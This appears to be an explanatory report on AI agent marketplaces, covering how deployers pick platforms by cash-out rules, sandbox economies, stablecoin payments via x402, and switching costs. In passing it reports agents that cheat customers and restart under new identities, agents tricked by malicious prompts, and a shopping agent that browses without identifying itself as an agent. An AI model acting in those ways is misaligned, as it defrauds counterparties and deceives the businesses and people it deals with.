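# Venue shopping by AI agent deployers and competition among sandbox operators

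## What agent sandboxes, conversion and venue shopping are

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Some agents sell services to other agents, buy computing time or data, and earn credits or tokens for the people who run them. Those people can often choose among several platforms, which may differ in how much of an agent's earnings they allow to be converted into ordinary money. Venue shopping is the practice of choosing a platform, or a legal jurisdiction, for the rules it applies. The main uncertainty with agents is whether a limit on cashing out can last when the firms subject to it are free to leave.

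### A firm with two platforms to choose from

Suppose a small translation firm runs an agent that takes jobs from other firms' agents. The firm is the deployer, meaning the person or company that runs an agent and receives what it earns. It registers the agent on a platform that pays in credits with a face value of one dollar each. The platform's operator, the organisation that runs the market and sets its rules, lets deployers cash out a fifth of their earnings. If the agent earns 1,000 credits in a month, the firm can collect $200 and has to spend the other 800 credits on the platform. A rival platform offers the same work at the same pay with no cash-out limit, so the firm could collect all $1,000 there.

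Conversion means turning credits into money or goods outside the platform. An operator's openness is the share of earnings it lets deployers convert, from 0 to 1. The first platform has an openness of 0.2 and the rival has an openness of 1, a difference of $800 a month in cash. The firm may lose less than that by staying, because it can still spend locked credits on the platform. If it needs $300 of computing time a month anyway and can pay for it in credits, it loses $500 a month by staying.

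A deployer that leaves a platform may also lose much of its agent's ratings, work history and regular customers. In *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms* (2026), the return on an agent depends on things the platform holds, including routing history (the record of which tasks went to which agent), credentials and reputation. Portability is the extent to which a deployer can use such assets on another platform. A deployer that moves to get unlimited conversion still needs a gateway, a business such as an exchange, a bank or a card network through which credits must pass to become money. An operator that promises full conversion cannot deliver it if no gateway will handle the payments.

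Deployers and operators have different kinds of control. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisational boundaries, the deploying organisation governs its own agents, while a mediating platform, or an agreement among the parties, governs what passes between them. A conversion limit is a platform control. The translation firm can instruct its agent to be careful, honest or frugal, but it can avoid the one-fifth rule only by moving to another platform.

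### The sandbox economy and its boundary

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), by a group mostly at Google DeepMind, gives the fullest account of fencing off agent trade in this way. It defines a sandbox economy as a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents transact with one another, and it classifies such economies by origin and permeability. An economy is intentional if somebody built it for a purpose, such as safe experimentation, and spontaneous if it arose as a by-product of people adopting agents. Permeability is the extent to which events inside the sandbox can affect the human economy, and vice versa.

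The two properties vary independently, so a deliberately built economy can be wide open and an accidental one partly closed, for instance because people and agents find it awkward to pay each other. Tomašev and colleagues expect the present course to lead to an economy that is both spontaneous and highly permeable. They concede that in practice this would mean agents simply taking part in the existing economy, but they keep the word "sandbox" to compare that outcome with the alternatives. The sites for agent work that appeared in early 2026 around the open-source agent project OpenClaw look like an early case of spontaneous origin. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) lists them in an appendix. Each site had a designer, but nobody designed the collection of sites, which is the level at which operators compete.

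Tomašev and colleagues give contagion as a key reason to restrict a sandbox's permeability. They point to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading set off a sudden collapse in share prices. Agents transact faster than people can supervise, and a similar crash inside a permeable sandbox could spill into the human economy. Agents that cheat one another in a permeable market also take money from people outside it, whereas the losses in a sealed market stay inside. Tomašev and colleagues say that perhaps the most significant challenge is that agents in a permeable sandbox could gradually take over human jobs outside it and widen inequality, as those who can afford the best agents pull further ahead. Spillover harm is any such damage that one venue's openness causes and other venues or outsiders bear.

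One remedy Tomašev and colleagues propose is a currency only for agents, which would insulate the rest of the economy from high-speed agent trade. They allow that deployers might exchange it for ordinary money, but want regulation, and perhaps human oversight, to keep these exchanges from undoing the separation. They do not propose a cap on the share of earnings a deployer may convert. The closest idea to a cap in the paper is a design principle for community currencies, which are local currencies that towns or associations issue for use among their members. The principle is that holders should not be able to exchange the currency at all, though a softer version permits exchange up to a fairly low limit. The one-fifth rule in the example resembles the softer version.

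"A fully impermeable sandbox would be useless", Tomašev and colleagues write, because agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses, who pay and expect payment in ordinary currencies. If neither credits nor translations could leave the sandbox, the translation firm would get nothing it could use from its agent's work. A follow-up paper, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), calls this the leakage problem. An agent market has economic value because it can affect the real world, and every channel through which it does so is also a possible route for harm. "Useless" is a little too strong as a general verdict, since Tomašev and colleagues themselves suggest that agents for high-risk sectors might first be tested in a sealed environment, but it holds for a market in which deployers hope to make money.

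Openness and permeability are therefore related but distinct. An operator could set openness to zero and still run a permeable market, because the agents' work product leaves the platform, deployers buy credits with dollars, or agents displace human workers. Conversion is one of several channels, and it deserves separate attention because deployers care about it most directly and an operator can quantify it.

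### Who controls permeability

Tomašev and colleagues call permeability "the critical and controllable design variable", but they also describe it as a collective property that no single actor controls. They say that changing it requires solving a collective action problem, in which each party's own best choice leads to a result they would all rather avoid. They see the difficulty of coordination as a main reason why the default path leads to a permeable economy.

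The two statements are compatible if we distinguish an operator's own rule from the state of the whole market, and some invented numbers show how much the two can differ. Suppose the two platforms in the example each pay out a million credits a month, and every deployer converts as much as it may. Deployers then convert 200,000 credits on the first platform and a million on the second, or 60% of all earnings. Now suppose the first operator cuts its openness from 0.2 to 0. If nobody moves, the overall share falls to 50%. If half of the first platform's business moves to the rival, the rival pays out 1.5 million credits, all of them convertible, and the overall share rises to 75%. If more than a fifth of its business moves, the stricter operator has made the market as a whole more permeable.

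The claim about collective properties relies on a citation to the economist Thomas Schelling rather than an original model. Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) begins with ice hockey players who went without helmets even after a stick injured the brain of Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins. One player told *Newsweek* that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, that he didn't wear one "because the other guys don't", and that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one. Green's teammate Don Awrey announced that he would wear a helmet from then on, whatever anybody said, but Schelling remarked that Boston television viewers knew he did not.

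The anecdote illustrates a version of the prisoner's dilemma with many players. Each person chooses whether to restrain themselves. Each does better by not holding back, whatever the others do, but everyone is better off when more of the others hold back. Schelling used *k* for the smallest number of people who can restrain themselves while the rest do not, and still end up better off than if nobody had. The free riders outside such a group do better still. Sometimes no partial group is large enough. For example, if enough ships keep hunting whales without limit, the ships that observe a quota gain nothing by it, however many they are.

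Sandbox operators seem to fit Schelling's analysis in that each is pulled towards doing what its rivals do, and the number who hold back matters. But Schelling considered only identical people making an either-or choice, whereas operators differ in size and can set openness anywhere between 0 and 1. Hockey players also suffer their own head injuries, which is why they would welcome a rule. If most of the spillover harm from conversion falls on people who are neither operators nor deployers, operators may have no shared interest in a limit, and what looks like a failure to coordinate would be closer to ordinary pollution. Which description is right depends on how much of the damage comes back to the operators, for example through lost customers or regulation.

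The "no single actor" claim of Tomašev and colleagues also depends on the kind of market. It is most likely to hold where there are many operators and no authority over all of them. A dominant operator, a gateway that handled most of the payments, or a government could shift permeability a good deal by itself. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) discusses requiring every agent that makes contracts to be registered to a legally accountable person or firm, and suggests that agents may need to be built to operate only on approved platforms. A state that enforced such rules would leave deployers within its reach with fewer venues.

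### Other things that go by the name of sandbox

Programmers use "sandbox" for an isolated environment where a program can run without affecting the rest of the computer. *Distributional AGI Safety* calls for both kinds of sandbox, with each agent inside its own software sandbox and the whole population inside an economic one. A software sandbox restricts what a program can do to files, networks and other programs, but it doesn't control whether the firm that owns it can cash out the program's earnings.

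Regulators use "sandbox" in a third sense. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised scheme in which firms try out a new product on a limited scale. Tomašev and colleagues recommend such schemes for piloting agent economies, for example to manage a university campus's energy grid. Such a pilot might contain a sandbox economy, but the scheme itself is a relationship between a firm and a public authority, and it is normally temporary. From here on, "sandbox" means a sandbox economy.

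### Choosing an operator and choosing a country

Both deployers and platform operators shop for venues. When the translation firm moves its agent to the platform without a limit, it accepts a different company's terms of service but stays under the same tax office and courts. A platform operator can change which government's rules apply to it by setting up in a country whose law lets it redeem credits freely. Its deployers may notice only that the limit is gone.

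The two are easy to confuse, because a deployer that picks a foreign platform seems to be picking a foreign country, but they need different remedies. An agreement among operators to hold openness at 0.2 would deal with deployers who play one platform off against another, but would do little about a new operator that sets up abroad and never signs. An agreement among governments would address the new operator, but would leave operators free to undercut one another within the law.

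The two choices also reinforce each other. An operator in a permissive country can offer foreign deployers terms that operators in their own countries may not match, provided that gateways will deal with it and the deployers' governments do not prevent it. *Distributional AGI Safety* calls for international coordination so that no safe havens exist for misaligned agents, and leaves open whether agent markets will span borders or stay within national economies. If each country confined its deployers to platforms under its own law, operators would gain little by moving abroad, and only domestic platforms would compete for deployers.

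### Regulatory competition and its races

Regulatory competition occurs when rule-makers change their rules to attract or keep people or firms that can choose whose rules to follow. The term comes from the study of governments, but it also applies to sandbox operators, whose terms of service govern deployers much as a local law would.

*The Puzzle of Regulatory Competition* (Radaelli, 2004) describes a race to the bottom in which one country lowers its standards to draw in business, the others lose business and lower theirs, and all end up worse off than if they had coordinated. By this definition, platforms that loosen their limits one after another are racing to the bottom only if the result is worse for those it affects, and losing a limit that protected nobody would not make it worse. *Distributional AGI Safety* uses the phrase for a race among agents, where costly safety checks put careful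 agents at a disadvantage against careless ones in the same market.

A race to the top is competition that improves the rules. Radaelli associates the argument with the political scientist David Vogel, who observed that when one jurisdiction raises its standards, others may follow to keep access to its market. Vogel called this the California effect and contrasted it with the Delaware effect, in which competition weakens the rules. The latter is named after the US state where more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies have incorporated, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Investor Wealth Grows With Delaware's Politically Balanced Judiciary*. Corporate finance researchers use "Delaware effect" to mean a higher market value among companies incorporated there. Subramanian (2004), in *The Disappearing Delaware Effect*, found this only among small firms, and only from 1991 to 1996. This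 report uses the term in Vogel's sense.

Competition need not end at either extreme. *The Race to the Middle* (2025) describes US states converging on mainstream rules, partly because companies want regimes they already know and partly because a state that stays close to the others runs less risk of federal intervention. Radaelli would drop the terms "top" and "bottom" as elusive and value-laden. That objection has some force here, since a deployer who wants to withdraw its money will not regard full conversion as the bottom. "Looser" and "stricter" describe what an operator has done without judging it.

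*Regulatory Races* (Carruthers and Lamoreaux, 2016), a survey covering labour rules, environmental protection, corporate governance and banking, identifies two conditions for a race to start: firms must move because of differences in regulation, and governments must set their rules to influence those moves. It found that both hold only in rare circumstances. More often, political pressures within each place produced a patchwork of different rules. A race between sandboxes would likewise require deployers to move over a conversion limit and operators to set the limit with that in mind. Registering an agent on another website is plainly easier than relocating a factory, so the survey's findings may not carry over to sandboxes, but they are still a good reason not to assume a race.

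Nobody appears to have studied directly how sandbox operators compete over conversion. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) describes the application of standard ideas about market dominance and entry to agent marketplaces as "largely unexplored". *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms* comes closer than most, but it covers what developers invest and can carry away, not what deployers can cash out. The evidence therefore has to come from simple models, the published terms of existing agent platforms, and older markets where participants could choose which rules applied to them. A company chooses a government when it picks a state for its charter, and a private venue with its own rulebook when it picks a stock exchange. The choice of stock exchange is closer in form to the translation firm's position. In crypto trading, customers choose exchanges while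 the exchanges choose countries, so the two kinds of venue shopping occur together and are hard to tell apart in the data.

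## What agent platforms let deployers take out in 2026

Some services let an agent earn money by selling work or data, while others are wallets that an agent can only spend from. A conversion limit matters only where agents earn, because a deployer that funds a wallet itself has no earnings there to withdraw.

Most of the earning venues pay in stablecoins, crypto tokens that an issuer promises to keep worth a fixed sum, usually one dollar. The two most widely traded are Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC. A deployer paid in either one holds something much closer to cash than the credits in the translation firm's example.

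### Marketplaces where agents earn

The crypto exchange OKX, which has about 150 million users, opened a marketplace called OKX.AI in beta on 30 June 2026. Developers list agents and set prices on one side of it, and agents post tasks on the other, according to The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026). Buyers pay in USDT or USDG, which are both dollar stablecoins. For complex work, a contract holds the payment in escrow until the agent delivers. For standard services, the buyer pays immediately for each request. According to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026), OKX's marketing chief said the site was meant for crypto developers and for solo entrepreneurs who want to automate parts of their businesses. The developers, at least, probably already have crypto wallets.

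The set-up instructions for *Sharp*, an odds service that its developer listed as Agent #6323, show that a developer can receive payment for sales without asking OKX for a withdrawal. The developer signs in to OKX's agent wallet with an email address, registers the service and gives a receiving address on X Layer, OKX's own blockchain. Payments then arrive at that address in USDT0, a version of USDT that works across blockchains.

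OKX's *Web3 Build API Terms* (2023), last updated in March 2026, cover the developer tools behind such payments. OKX says that money goes directly from the caller's address to the payee's, and that it cannot modify, reverse or refund a payment once the payer has submitted a signed authorisation. It generally charges a fixed fee or a share of the developer's revenue, whichever is higher, and may ask for proof of identity depending on how heavily a developer uses the tools. It reserves the right to refuse service to any wallet or developer at any time and for any reason. OKX can therefore shut an agent out of future work but, by its own account, cannot take back what the agent has already been paid.

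OKX promises in *Build for AI Agent* that nobody, including OKX, can touch the private keys in its agent wallet, but it also advertises that the wallet grades each transaction for risk and blocks those rated critical. According to The Paypers' *OKX launches marketplace for AI agents to transact*, OKX is also applying its exchange's fraud detection and compliance systems to the marketplace. A deployer who keeps earnings in OKX's wallet therefore accepts that some transfers may fail, but these checks target suspicious transactions and don't limit the share of earnings the deployer can withdraw.

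The OpenClaw project gave much smaller operators a market to target. *Governance by Design* (2026) estimates from web traffic and downloads that OpenClaw has more than two million monthly users. Moltbook, a social network for agents, registered over 770,000 agents in about a week, but only about 90,000 were active during a three-week study. Registration figures for agent sites are therefore a poor guide to how much business they do.

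Claw Earn, one of the sites serving OpenClaw agents, has unusually detailed rules. According to AI Agent Store's *Claw Earn*, a buyer locks USDC in an escrow contract on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase developed. The agent that takes the job posts a stake, which it forfeits if it fails to deliver. When the buyer approves the work, the contract pays 90% of the price to the agent and 10% to the operator. If the buyer does nothing for 48 hours, the contract treats the work as approved. On an 80 USDC job, a new agent would stake 24 USDC and, after approval, receive 72 USDC plus its stake.

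Claw Earn admits any wallet with money in it and doesn't require an email address. Its operator says the escrow contracts have no pause function and no emergency withdrawal. The platform's limits deal with trust between buyers and workers. An agent with fewer than three ratings needs the buyer's approval to start tasks worth more than 100 USDC, and a poorly rated buyer who rejects work may have to wait for part of the refund. Neither rule restricts what a worker does with its pay.

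Rival sites set different terms. ClawQuests takes 5% of each bounty, according to ClawHub, a directory of add-ons for OpenClaw. ClawHub's *ClawQuests Protocol Skill* tells agents to register an identity on the blockchain before claiming work. That identity belongs to the agent and need not reveal the agent's owner. ClawTasks at first offered USDC bounties for which workers staked part of the reward, according to BestHub's *Clawdbot Evolves*. By 7 February 2026 it offered only unpaid tasks, according to StartClaw's *ClawTasks quick start* (2026), so new work there earned nothing to withdraw.

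Several sites pay in credits, which brings them closer to the sandbox currencies discussed earlier. ClawdWork, launched on 4 February 2026, gives workers 97% of the job fee and each newcomer $100 of free credit, according to Product Hunt's *ClawdWork* (2026). Agents can also earn credits on Pinchwork and on the marketplace in ClawHub's *ClawLabor*. It is unclear whether deployers can cash out any of these credits. ClawdWork could hardly redeem its free credits at face value, since anyone could register many agents and collect $100 for each. If credits on these sites cannot be cashed out, the sites' openness is zero, but that may be because a small operator has not built a payout system, and nothing suggests that any of them chose credits to protect the outside economy.

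A few boards, by contrast, pay ordinary money. Toku sends the worker 85% of each job's price in dollars through the payment company Stripe as soon as the buyer accepts the work, and TaskBounty pays rewards for fixing software bugs into a bank account. Trends.vc's *How AI Became Worth Less Than The Workers It Replaced* contrasts them with boards that hold escrow on a blockchain and require each worker to have a wallet that can sign transactions. That requirement stalled an agent called Andy. The sums can be tiny. One agent collected $14.99 from seven contracts and then lost $12.60 to disputes.

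Agentverse, an older platform from the crypto project Fetch.ai, had over 36,000 registered agents in early 2026, when Dey and Viradecha (2026) tested its programming interface for *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web*. Agents there can charge in ordinary money through Stripe, in USDC, or in FET, the project's own token. Because deployers can ask for dollars or USDC, the operator can't restrict conversion just by controlling its own token. Anyone can register an agent without approval. Dey and Viradecha found no compliance registry of agents, no procedure for disputes and no dashboard of earnings. An operator would need records of each deployer's earnings to enforce a cap of one-fifth, so the missing dashboard suggests that Agentverse is far from being able to enforce one.

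Since August 2026, Coinbase Business has offered a checkout that lets businesses accept agents' payments in USDC, which Coinbase says they can "withdraw on demand" (PYMNTS, *Coinbase Enables Businesses to Get Paid by AI Agents*, 2026). The translation firm could use the checkout to sell to other companies' agents without joining a marketplace.

### How an x402 payment reaches a wallet

OKX.AI and Coinbase Business both use x402, an open standard for payments between machines. The name comes from 402, the code a web server sends when it requires payment. Suppose the translation firm's agent charges 2 USDC a page, and another company's agent wants a page translated. The sequence below follows *x402 concepts* and *x402 protocol reference*, both from Fireblocks, a company that sells crypto custody services.

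1. The buyer's agent sends its request. The firm's server replies with code 402 and a list of acceptable ways to pay, each with its own terms.
2. The buyer's agent picks one and signs an authorisation for that payment with its private key. The signature covers details such as the amount.
3. The agent sends the request again with the signed authorisation attached.
4. The firm's server passes the authorisation to a facilitator, a service that checks the signature and submits the transfer to the blockchain.
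5. The transfer moves 2 USDC from the buyer's address to the firm's, and the server delivers the translation.

An operator can act as the facilitator, the service that puts signed payments on the blockchain. OKX's *Payment settlement* documents one such service, run by OKX. But the role gives an operator little power to set a limit, because a facilitator carries out an instruction that somebody else has signed. Bank of AI, which supplies x402 software for OpenClaw agents, says that facilitators cannot modify payment terms and that neither side needs a user account. Fireblocks describes a partial exception for metered services, in which the payer signs a maximum and the facilitator picks the final amount. This gives the facilitator some say over what the buyer pays, but none over what the seller does with the money. A facilitator can also decline to process a payment, but sellers can run their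 own facilitators.

The operator can't enforce a cash-out rule once the firm has received the 2 USDC. In the earlier example, the operator could limit a deployer to cashing out one-fifth because the credits had value only if the operator honoured them. USDC is worth about a dollar on other platforms and on exchanges, and the firm can sell it without the operator's help. To keep openness at 0.2, an operator would have to pay in something else, keep the earnings in wallets it controlled, or write the delay or restriction into its escrow contract before releasing the money.

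The issuers of USDC and USDT can still freeze tokens at particular addresses, and an exchange can refuse a customer. OKX issues keys for automated access to its exchange only to verified users, so a developer who was paid on OKX.AI after giving little more than an email address may face an identity check when selling the tokens. OKX runs both the marketplace and the exchange, but the exchange, not the marketplace, requires the check.

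Convenience is probably enough to explain why operators chose this arrangement. Stablecoins spare them from issuing a currency and persuading people to accept it, and give sellers a steady price. *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) reports that even on the XRP Ledger, a blockchain with its own well-known token, the 13 million agent payments counted by the payments company Ripple settled in stablecoins.

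### Wallets and the limits that owners set

Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company, introduced wallets for agents on its network in August 2026. PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Issues AI Agents a Wallet and Identity* (2026) reported that the wallets let an agent buy things online within limits its creator sets, and link the agent to the person or organisation that owns it. Amazon's cloud division has a similar tool for OpenClaw agents. In the walkthrough that HKU SPACE's *Build OpenClaw agents that transact with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* reproduces, a person funds the wallet, approves the recipients and sets a budget that the agent can spend but not increase.

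Unlike a conversion limit, these limits protect the deployer from its own agent, and the deployer can usually lift them. Circle warns owners not to give an agent free access to their email, because anyone who can read the login codes sent there can change the wallet's spending policies. On the TON blockchain, according to TON Docs, an owner can withdraw the funds or switch off the agent at any time, so a low spending limit in such a wallet is not evidence that the owner's withdrawals are restricted.

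An operator could use the same technology, though. MetaMask, which makes a widely used crypto wallet, offers one for agents that limits how much can leave in any 24 hours. A marketplace that required deployers to keep their earnings in such a wallet, and set the limit itself, would have something close to a conversion cap. It would also have to stop deployers from being paid at another address, which OKX.AI and Claw Earn currently allow.

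Some agent wallets can send money as well as receive it. An agent with Coinbase's wallet can send USDC to any Ethereum address, according to Base's *CDP Agentic Wallet*, so it could forward its earnings to the deployer. Ant International, a payments company based in Singapore, announced a business account in September 2026 that an agent can hold. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) reported that the account checks the agent's identity, monitors its activity and lets the business step in, and that agents can pay one another as little as a millionth of a dollar. Ant covers all losses when a malicious prompt tricks an agent or the agent misreads an instruction. This gives Ant a financial reason to watch transactions closely, which an operator like Claw Earn lacks. Ant's guarantee covers its customers' losses but not damage to outsiders.

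The table sets the main services side by side. A dash means no information.

| Service and source | Currency | Taking money out | Fee | Limits on amounts | Identity check on owner | Who can block or hold funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agents can earn** | | | | | | |
| OKX.AI, from OKX | USDT, USDG | x402 payments go straight to the deployer's address | Usually a fixed fee or revenue share, whichever is higher | — | Depends on usage | OKX can refuse service; its own wallet blocks critical-risk transfers |
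| Claw Earn, from AI Agent Store | USDC | Contract pays the worker's wallet | 10% | 100 USDC for tasks that new agents start without approval | None to join | Escrow contract, until it pays out |
| ClawdWork, from Product Hunt | Credits | Unclear | 3% | — | — | — |
| Toku, from Trends.vc | Dollars | Through Stripe on acceptance | 15% | — | — | — |
| Agentverse, from Dey and Viradecha | Ordinary money, USDC, FET | Through Stripe or on a blockchain | — | — | Open registration; no compliance registry | — |
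| Coinbase Business, from PYMNTS | USDC | On demand | — | — | — | — |
| Ant's account for agents, from PYMNTS | — | — | — | Payments from $0.000001 | Checks the agent's identity | The business can step in |
| **Agents can only spend** | | | | | | |
| Cloudflare Wallets, from PYMNTS | — | Not applicable | — | Set by the creator | Links agent to owner | — |
| Amazon's AgentCore payments, from HKU SPACE | USDC in the demonstration | Not applicable | — | Budget set by a person | — | The person who sets the budget and recipients |

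### Merchants and banks that refuse agents

A shop may refuse to deal with an agent even if the agent has money to spend. Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can shop online, on 8 September 2026, and Amazon blocked it about two weeks later. Daodu reports that Muse's users now see a warning that access by an unauthorised AI agent breaks Amazon's terms of use. Amazon complained that Meta had not told it about the integration and that Muse does not identify itself as an agent while browsing. Meta replied that Muse cannot see passwords or payment details and that the user approves every purchase. Daodu points out that Amazon cannot check these safeguards because they operate inside Muse.

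JPMorgan Chase has barred outside agents from its customers' accounts. Daodu attributes both refusals to doubts about whom an agent represents and who would be liable for its mistakes. Proof, a Boston company, is trying to address the first doubt with a protocol named x401. It lets a website require proof of who owns an agent, checked against a government identity document and a biometric signature, before approving a transaction. Cloudflare made much the same case for its wallets, arguing that businesses that cannot tell a customer's assistant from a fraudster must either shut out all agents or risk letting fraudsters in.

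These refusals restrict how agents shop and use bank accounts. JPMorgan's ban does not by itself stop a deployer from selling USDC on an exchange and moving the dollars to its own JPMorgan account. The refusals may even make converting USDC to dollars more valuable. If an agent could buy everything its deployer needed with the USDC it earned, the deployer would have less reason to convert it. When a large retailer turns the agent away, the deployer has to convert the USDC and do the shopping itself.

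### Whether deployers move for easier withdrawal

None of these operators is known to cap the share of earnings that a deployer can convert. Agent Market, a smaller site, has the most explicit power over withdrawals. Its terms let it limit "settlement and withdrawal rights" where policy or risk problems affect payment, delivery or security. This sanction is for particular cases, so a deployer in good standing would not expect to lose access to four-fifths of its income.

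Operators advertise quick payment. Coinbase offers withdrawal on demand, OKX told developers that they would "earn automatically when work is completed", and Claw Earn makes a similar promise to agents. Neither OKX nor Claw Earn presents this as an escape from a rival's cash-out limit, probably because no prominent rival has one. Trends.vc found the agent boards competing on fees, which ranged from 3% to 15%, compared with 19.8% at Upwork, a freelance site that pays only people. On $1,000 of work, the gap between the cheapest and most expensive agent boards is $120, far less than the $800 that separated the two platforms in the translation firm's example. Trends.vc also suggested that a board able to pay into a bank account by Friday could beat one that charged two percentage points less. That is a guess about what deployers want, but it suggests operators could compete on the speed and convenience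 of withdrawal even without formal limits.

Claw Earn's operator is considering a token as another inducement. AI Agent Store's *Claw Earn Token Waitlist* says the planned token would reduce fees for serious users, and that early active users may qualify for free tokens. A platform that paid workers in its own token would regain some control over conversion, but the plan presents the token as a reward for activity, not a replacement for USDC.

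There appears to be no published record of deployers leaving one agent platform for another because the second let them withdraw more. Two ClawHub listings encourage deployers to use several platforms at once. *Agent Earner* is an add-on that looks for paid work on ClawTasks and another site, OpenWork, every 30 minutes. It had 3,100 downloads, although the directory advised users to treat it as untrusted if they could not verify its publisher. *OpenClaw Money Maker* tells owners to register on every platform it lists, allowing 5 to 30 minutes for each. Its list starts with PayAClaw, which pays in points, and puts software bounties worth $50 to $2,500 later. If owners followed that order, their main concern was not how easily they could turn earnings into cash, but a promotional guide is weak evidence of what they did.

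Registering everywhere would also make it harder to see deployers moving between platforms. A deployer with agents on five sites can send more work to the one with the best terms without closing its other accounts, so an operator that introduced a withdrawal cap might lose much of its business while its membership figures stayed the same. To detect venue shopping, a researcher would need to know how much each agent earned on each platform before and after a change in withdrawal rules. There have been few such changes to study, because most paying venues started with no withdrawal limit.

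## When it pays a deployer to move its agents

With no record of deployers actually moving, the best starting point is the sum that a deployer would do beforehand. A simple formula for the yearly value of a venue is

*V* = *E*(1 − *r*)[*c*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *c*)*u*]

Here *E* is the agent's yearly earnings at face value, and *r* is the share the deployer expects to lose to fraud or to the venue closing. The deployer converts a share *c* of what survives, which is the operator's openness, and pays a fee *f* on the amount converted. The rest stays on the platform, where each unit is worth *u* to the deployer. *u* is 1 if locked credits replace purchases the deployer would have made in cash, and 0 if they buy nothing it wants. The translation firm had 800 locked credits a month and needed $300 of computing time, so its *u* would be 0.375 if it had no use for the other 500.

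The table applies the formula to a larger deployer, using invented figures.

| | Strict venue | Open venue | Open venue with half the trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings at face value, *E* | $100,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Convertible share, *c* | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Fee, *f* | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Expected loss, *r* | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Worth of a locked unit, *u* | 0.3 | — | — |
| Yearly value, *V* | $43,164 | $88,200 | $44,100 |

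The open venue is worth about $45,000 a year more than the strict one, even though the deployer expects to lose a tenth of its earnings there. If the open venue has only half the trade, the advantage shrinks to $936. With equal trade, the deployer would have to expect to lose 56% of its earnings on the open venue for the strict one to be the better choice. A loss rate that high is far less likely than a new venue having half the trade of an established one. The strict venue would also be worth as much as the open one if *u* rose from 0.3 to about 0.87, meaning the deployer could buy most of what it needed with credits.

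Whether an open venue is riskier depends largely on how it treats identity. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can keep serving its customers honestly or cheat them once and start again from a damaged or new identity. A good reputation brings in business, which gives the agent more to lose but also more of other people's money to take. Cheating becomes more attractive as starting again becomes easier. A deployer should therefore expect a higher *r* where any wallet can join than where the operator checks who owns each agent, unless stakes or other penalties offset the difference.

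That is a difference in admission rules, though, and a conversion limit does not by itself reduce fraud. It may even increase the deployer's risk, because credits that the deployer cannot withdraw accumulate on the platform and may become worthless if it closes. A deployer paid directly to its own wallet risks only the jobs in progress.

Moving pays if the yearly gain, multiplied by the number of years the deployer plans ahead, exceeds the one-off switching cost *S*. If *S* is $10,000, the deployer recovers it in under three months when the agent does as much trade on the open venue as before, but needs more than ten years when it does half as much. Low trade may be temporary. If the agent takes a year to build up its business on the open venue, the deployer roughly breaks even that year, before switching costs, and gains about $45,000 in each later year. The deployer can count the slow start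 as lower earnings or as part of *S*, but not both.

### What switching costs consist of

Connectors, the code that links an agent to a platform's tools, data and payment system, are probably the easiest part to replace. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that customers have stayed with banks and payroll providers mainly to avoid the hassle of moving old data, updating recurring payments and notifying everyone concerned. These tasks have clear tests of success, so agents can do them, and the paper expects their cost to fall towards zero. The remaining obstacles would be information that the customer cannot export and trading partners who refuse to move.

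Permissions are harder to replace because other people have to grant them. A customer who let the translation agent read its contracts on one platform has not agreed to the same access on another. Open standards such as MCP and A2A let agents use tools and pass tasks between systems, but *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms*, by Chupeng Xie, points out that this compatibility does not transfer an agent's reputation or provide the user's consent to move its stored memory.

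Task records show what an agent has done and how well. Their value on a new platform depends on whether the platform believes them and finds them relevant. Chishti and Oyinloye (2026) observe in *AgentReputation* that competence in one kind of task does not reliably carry over to another, and that checks on agents' work range from light automated tests to costly expert review. Xie would therefore attach to each record the task, the version of the agent, the method of checking, the scope of authorisation and the date. A record of a thousand well-translated contracts is weak evidence of how an agent will perform if its owner has since replaced the underlying model.

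In the model by Gatta and colleagues, reputation consists of how good the ratings are and how much evidence supports them. An average of five stars from three jobs attracts less business than the same average from three thousand. A deployer that moves without its record loses both the ratings and the evidence, much as a cheat does when it takes a new name to escape a bad reputation.

The simulated job market in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* suggests how much an agent's reputation might matter. When each agent could take on more jobs at once, those with the best reputations captured a disproportionate share of the work. Inequality was greatest when all the jobs needed the same skill, with a Gini index of 0.70 (0 means equal shares), and fell to 0.24 with 64 types of skill. A newcomer should therefore find it easier to enter a market with many specialities. In one set of runs, each new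 result cut the weight of all earlier ones by 15%, so a rating lost half its influence after four or five more jobs. If real platforms did the same, a busy agent could rebuild its standing within days, but the 15% discount was a design choice, not a measurement.

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied ERC-8004, a standard for recording agents' identities and ratings on blockchains. They collected 173,473 registrations from three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Only 629 agents, or 0.4%, declared that they were registered on two or more chains. Among the 159 with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, scores on the two chains were practically unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05. Nearly all of these agents scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, but their scores on Base ranged from 40 to 100.

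The 0.4% figure understates the share of working agents that use several chains, because most registrations were placeholders. Roughly 12,000 had a valid file and listed at least one service. Even if all 629 agents on several chains were among those, they would make up only about 5%.

A more serious problem is that the ratings are easy to manipulate. Xiong and colleagues found that the median cost of faking or destroying a reputation was under six US cents on every chain, and their tests flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers as coordinated fakes. They warn that sharing ratings between chains now would spread manipulation from the weakest chain to the others. A new platform would therefore have good reason to ignore such ratings. A deployer also gives up very little by leaving behind a score that anyone could buy for a few cents, though customers who know its work from experience are worth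 much more to it.

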